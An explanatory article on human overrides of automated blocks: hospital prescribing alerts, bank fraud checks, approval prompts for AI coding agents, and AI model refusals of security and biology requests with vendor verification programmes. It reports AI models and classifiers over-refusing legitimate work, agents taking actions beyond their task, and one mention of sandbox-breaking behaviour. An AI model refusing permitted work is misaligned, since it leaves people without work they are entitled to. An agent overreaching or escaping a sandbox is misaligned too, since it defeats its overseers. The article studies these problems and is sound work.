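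The researchers measured whether clinicians gave up the order, not whether they were right to, and didn't establish how much bleeding the block prevented. The trial therefore doesn't show that the clinicians' judgment was better overall. But some patients do need both drugs, including some people with HIV. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals received the combination. Although the computer could detect the combination, the clinician was more likely to know why the patient needed it.

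All four problems occurred even though clinicians could override the block with a phone call. Bank customers are in a similar position when they have to phone a fraud team before a booking expires. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom said hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of blocking isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

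The two experiments measured opposite errors, so they conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic counted dangerous actions that people let through, while the ethics board acted because a block had delayed needed treatments. A fair comparison of people and filters has to include both kinds of error.

### When overriding becomes a habit

Most medical alerts are easier to dismiss than Strom's. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported that alerts improved prescribing. The benefit appeared in 8 of the 13 randomized trials and 50 of the 56 other studies, which suggests that weaker study designs may have exaggerated it. Few studies measured patient outcomes.

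Clinicians override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Expert reviewers considered 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. For alerts about drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are bad or that clinicians aren't reading them.

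If clinicians weigh each drug allergy alert, their overrides should depend on facts about the patient. For example, they should override more often when the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, since that patient can probably take it again. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers 101,492 alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. The rate was 98.9% for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for those with no record of receiving it. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, clinicians overrode 98.5%.

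Many of those alerts should not have appeared. About half were for a drug the patient had received after the allergy was recorded, so a clinician had probably already dismissed the same warning for that patient. The alert system did not apply any earlier confirmation, much like a bank that declines a payment the customer has already confirmed.

Clinicians responded very differently to a rarer alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. There were only 2,361 alerts in five years, and clinicians overrode 37% of them. They overrode about 60% if the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only about 4% otherwise. Previous use doesn't prove that a drug is safe, but it is a relevant reason to override an alert, and it clearly affected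 these decisions.

Speed is another sign of habit. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, examined 66,049 alerts to doctors at a Singapore hospital campus about whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 91% of them, usually in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the 60th. Some of the speed-up comes from recognising a familiar message, but three seconds leaves little time to think about the patient. Senior doctors were about as quick as junior ones.

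Whether clinicians accept a reminder seems to depend more on how often it repeats than on how long it has been in use. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder they received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more were repeats about the same patient. But when the clinic introduced six new reminders, acceptance didn't decline over the following months.

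Asking more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets 300, mostly routine. The second may approve a malicious action that the first would have caught. Approvals given by habit are also a poor basis for future permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A system that stops asking after ten approvals may be treating a tired user's clicks as lasting permission.

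### People deciding on what a filter has flagged

The most direct recent experiment is Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Their task required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond it.

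In one group of 44 participants, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and asked each participant about the other ten, which included all seven extra actions and three that the task required. Blocking all ten would have stopped every extra action but also prevented more than a quarter of the required work. Participants approved about 89% of the flagged actions that the task required, judging by how many they completed, but they also approved 46% of the extra ones.

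Another group of 34 decided on all 18 actions and approved 40% of the extra ones. The people who faced fewer questions spent longer on each, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but weren't stricter. Asking less often may not be enough to make people more careful, although 18 questions are probably too few to tire anyone.

The 46% isn't really an error rate, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the participant hadn't asked for it, and people can be glad of something they didn't ask for. In the group with the model, 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 30% approved a public post saying they were travelling. The model correctly classified both as outside the task, but only the user could say whether she wanted them. No real money or privacy was at stake, so people may have approved more than they would in their own lives.

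### How much is a yes worth?

The multiplier from the section on scams also applies to these experiments. It is the share of bad cases that get a yes divided by the share of good cases that get one. The closer it is to 1, the less a yes helps distinguish good cases from bad ones.

| What the person approves | Yes to a bad case | Yes to a good case | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment flagged as stolen-card fraud (assumed figures) | 2% | 95% | × 0.02 |
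| Flagged action in Yan's experiment | 46% | 89% | × 0.52 |
| Command in Anthropic's study | 86% | 97% | × 0.89 |
| Payment flagged as an authorised scam (assumed figures) | 90% | 95% | × 0.95 |

Anthropic didn't publish how often its testers approved harmless commands, so the 97% comes from ordinary users. If the testers' rate was similar, their approval of a command was nearly as weak as evidence as a deceived customer's confirmation of a scam payment. In Yan's experiment, an approval roughly halved the odds that an action was outside the task.

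A fraud text has three advantages over a permission prompt. It is rarer. In the first section's example, the bank flags 400 of every 100,000 payments, so a customer who makes 500 payments a year would get about two texts, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 prompts in one session. It is also easier to answer. The customer has usually just tried to buy something and only has to confirm that she did, which she knows and the bank doesn't. A developer didn't choose the agent's command and may not know what it will do. Finally, a customer who mistakenly says yes could lose money or face a long dispute, while the testers lost nothing. Clinicians are in between, because they chose the drug and know the patient but may know less than the software about a drug interaction.

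The assumed 2% would probably rise if a bank sent texts much more often, because customers might start answering yes without reading them. The heaviest card users would probably do this first.

The evidence supports letting a person override a filter when the decision depends on something she knows first-hand, such as whether she made a payment or why a patient needs a drug. This holds only if the system asks rarely and shows her what she is approving. The evidence doesn't support letting her unblock a technically dangerous command with a quick click. Auto mode requires the user to name the branch she wants to force-push, which is better evidence of a considered decision than pressing "approve", because she has to know what she is authorising.

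None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for coding agents, where a filter blocks a command and explains why, but the project's owner insists on running it. People might judge much better in that case than Anthropic's testers did. Anthropic still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on.

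## Why do AI models refuse users who explain or verify themselves?

A writer for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to explain how a piece of malware targeting Claude Code stole login tokens. Claude Code blocked the question under Anthropic's usage policy and linked to an application form for security professionals. Anthropic took three hours to verify the writer, and Claude Code then answered the same question.

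Users can override many of a coding agent's blocks, partly because the main risk is to their own projects, but an explanation of malware could help someone attack a stranger.

### The model and the classifier

Either an AI model or a separate classifier run by its developer can block a request. Developers train the model to turn down some requests, in which case the user gets an ordinary reply declining to help. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that the classifiers look for danger in both the user's messages and the model's replies.

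The model and the classifier can each block a request, so satisfying one may not be enough. If a user explains her purpose, the model may accept the request, but a classifier can still stop the exchange. Even if the developer then approves her and relaxes the classifier, the model may still decline. OpenAI tells its approved security customers to expect both "system-level" blocks and "model-level" refusals.

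Sometimes the user gets an answer from a different model instead of a refusal. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable, which is widely available and has stricter safeguards, and as Claude Mythos, which requires approval. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

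### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal is when an AI system refuses an acceptable request. Researchers usually measure it by sending a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it refuses. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, has 250 of these, including a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. It also has 200 unsafe requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 harmless requests that sound risky, which language models produced by rewriting harmful ones.

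Both benchmarks score one reply to one message, so they can't show whether a model changes its answer after the user explains herself. Testing the model alone would also miss any blocks by separate classifiers.

Recent models do well on tests of this kind. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Opus 5's over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had very low rates when Anthropic tested them on topics such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing.

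Independent testers who used Fable 5 with its classifiers running got very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two of these evaluations. In a set of ten tests of economically useful tasks run by Artificial Analysis, Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A model can therefore have a very low over-refusal rate in its developer's tests and still be of little use to biologists.

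The score also depends on how the tester counts fallback answers. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Fable answers 92 of them and gets 69 right, and Opus answers the other eight and gets five right. Artificial Analysis included fallback answers, which would give a score of 74. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure, which would give 69. The score of 74 is closer to what a customer receives, and 69 is the part of it that came from Fable.

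Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. After an update, Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, than with 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

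Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, and if people asked both versions for similar things, around 60% of the cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.1 were unnecessary. The figures don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistaken.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both look for weaknesses in software, defenders to fix them and attackers to break in. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

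| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, an attack on a system to find its weaknesses | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known weaknesses, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

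The blocks in the last two rows come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. To be fairly sure of catching dangerous requests, Anthropic sets the classifier to block some requests it would prefer to allow, and only those that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier can therefore block a harmless question even when it is working as intended.

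The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It also argued that the blocks let it release the model to everyone else. When the possible loss is that large, blocking can be the less damaging mistake even if very few of the people asking mean harm. But this argument requires estimating the harm each kind of question could do, and it is much weaker for homework about cells than for work on dangerous viruses.

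Anthropic's boundaries also aren't entirely consistent. The company classed taking malware apart to see how it works as benign for Fable 5. Yet in October, its *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply for approval.

### Why a typed explanation counts for little

According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authorisation. A user can state both in one sentence, but an attacker can make the same claim. If legitimate testers and attackers are equally likely to type "I'm an authorised tester", the sentence doesn't change the odds of misuse, just as a deceived bank customer's answer doesn't change the odds of fraud. Repeating the sentence doesn't help, because an attacker can repeat it too.

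Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, therefore tells it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. It can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large.

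Context can still change the answer. For example, Claude may say more about the maximum dose of a drug if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, although Claude's constitution warns that people also pose as professionals to get help they shouldn't have. Under this approach, an explanation matters most when a mistake would do limited harm. For a few extreme cases, such as serious help with biological weapons, the constitution sets fixed limits that no argument can change.

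OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by where they come from in the system. A user who claims in a message to work for OpenAI still has only a user's authority.

A stated bad purpose counts for more than a stated good one. The Model Spec lets a model refuse help it would otherwise give if the user says she wants to hurt someone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* likewise prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from approved professionals. This makes sense because an attacker has an obvious reason to claim a good purpose, so that claim is weaker evidence than a statement of malicious intent, which a defender has no reason to make.

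### What the verification programmes check

A typed claim is easy to fake, so Anthropic and OpenAI verify some security professionals in advance, much as 3-D Secure verifies cardholders.

In April, only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was trying to make its tools available to many more defenders. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

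| Anthropic's tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking reported weaknesses | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness) | Two weeks, but currently longer |
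| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show evidence of its skills and of the company's security programme. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

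These checks are much stronger than a typed explanation, but they mostly establish who the applicant is. A team confirms once, when it applies, that its tests are authorised. That confirmation can't show that the team has permission to test the system it asks about three months later. A genuine professional could also misuse the access, which is one reason Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so it can look for abuse.

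Anthropic can turn down an applicant who has proved her identity, because it also considers whether someone could pass the capabilities on or force the applicant's organisation to give them access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a product suite called Daybreak. Its two tiers are Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work and accepts individuals and organisations, and Daybreak Red, which covers advanced security assessments and accepts applications only from organisations. Approval reduces refusals on some models but not others, as these examples from OpenAI show.

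| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An individual with Blue can't use the newest models with fewer refusals, no matter how well she has proved her identity. OpenAI requires more evidence for stronger models.

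Both companies also check how well the applicant protects her account, since anyone who steals an approved account gets its access too. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in, and doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access won't allow long-lived keys at all, so a stolen key would be useful only briefly.

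Approval lifts only some blocks. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval for security work also does not affect the biology safeguards. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from testing any system without its owner's permission.

### Approved users who still get blocked

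Anthropic warns that approved users may encounter "some model refusals and classifier blocks for allowed security work". In an earlier version of its guidance, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic also said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form.

Some of these blocks happen because the request doesn't include the user's approval. At OpenAI, Daybreak is off by default. An administrator has to enable it for specific users or projects, and in the Codex app the user also has to switch it on before sending a request. If a program calls GPT-6.1 Terra without the Daybreak setting, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards even though it has approved the organisation. Card programmes can likewise fail to pass on a customer's confirmation.

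Anthropic ties approval to one organisation's account, so a researcher who switches to her personal workspace loses it. An administrator can also cut off colleagues by accident. If an organisation using the Console, Anthropic's service for developers, exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, every workspace loses that access until the number of users is back within the limit.

Even when the settings are right, OpenAI says a safeguard may still stop a request that seems high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous. Approved users can report a mistaken block to its support team, but support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. That would be especially frustrating for the Daybreak Blue users who lost their access because of a technical error in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI apologised and asked them to apply again under its current requirements,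 but didn't guarantee that it would restore their access.

### The complaints of 2026

In April, security researchers found that Claude Code had begun to block work it had helped with days earlier. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions of exploit development and got the same error each time. If Claude flagged anything earlier in a conversation as a violation, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and researchers then had to start over.

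AI models probably refuse these users because the classifier reads the earlier conversation along with each new message. When a user replies "this is my own system," the text that caused the block is still in the conversation, so she may be blocked again even if her explanation is true.

People who don't work in security ran into blocks too. yurukusa's *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* collects reports from users who were installing software on electronic devices, checking their own servers or making their own programs more secure. Some said every later message in the session also failed. This unofficial list comes from complaints, so, like the ombudsman decisions, it doesn't show how common the problem was.

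The company a user complains to may not control the block. A user of the code editor Cursor posted *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* on its forum. The reply said that the error came straight from Anthropic and Cursor was only passing it on. It also said that Opus 4.7 had stricter filters than the previous version and was producing many false positives on legitimate code. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* described similar reports from developers and researchers.

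Verification helped some of the people who complained. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton says he got the same error in April and was approved for dual-use work a few days after applying. Anthropic told him he still couldn't use Claude for things like writing ransomware.

### What the blocks cost defenders

Becker argued that the blocks mainly hurt defenders, because serious attackers run models on their own computers. He said no sophisticated attacker would reveal a valuable undisclosed weakness by typing it into Anthropic's service. This is a good argument against blocking help that other models already give. It is weaker when a company's model can do something that the freely available ones can't, since an attacker would have a reason to risk revealing the weakness.

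Anthropic partly accepts this. It aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses that other widely available models couldn't find, and to let it find most others. It also agreed with security experts' long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find weaknesses and disclose them responsibly. But because of the safety margin, Anthropic still blocked many requests it considered low-risk.

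How much an unapproved defender loses depends on how much better the restricted model is. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 known weaknesses, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Pogorelec. That is a difference of about 150 weaknesses. A Fable user whose request is blocked gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8, with its safeguards on, so she may lose more. However, the test used published weaknesses, and the gap could be larger or smaller for new ones.

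In June, dozens of security leaders made a similar point about a different kind of restriction, warning that a US government crackdown on Anthropic could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the crackdown had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

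Verification reduces these problems more for some defenders than for others. A large security firm can usually point to an accreditation or a public record of weaknesses it has found. A small testing firm without either must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers to get Red Team Access from Anthropic. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, and the firm must apply separately to use Claude for its clients. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so some defenders can't apply.

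Two days is a short wait for a planned research project but a long one for someone whose network is already infected. She can avoid the delay by applying before she needs access, but only if she knows her work is likely to be blocked. The AppSec Santa writer seems to have learned about the programme only from the refusal message received after asking for an explanation of the malware.
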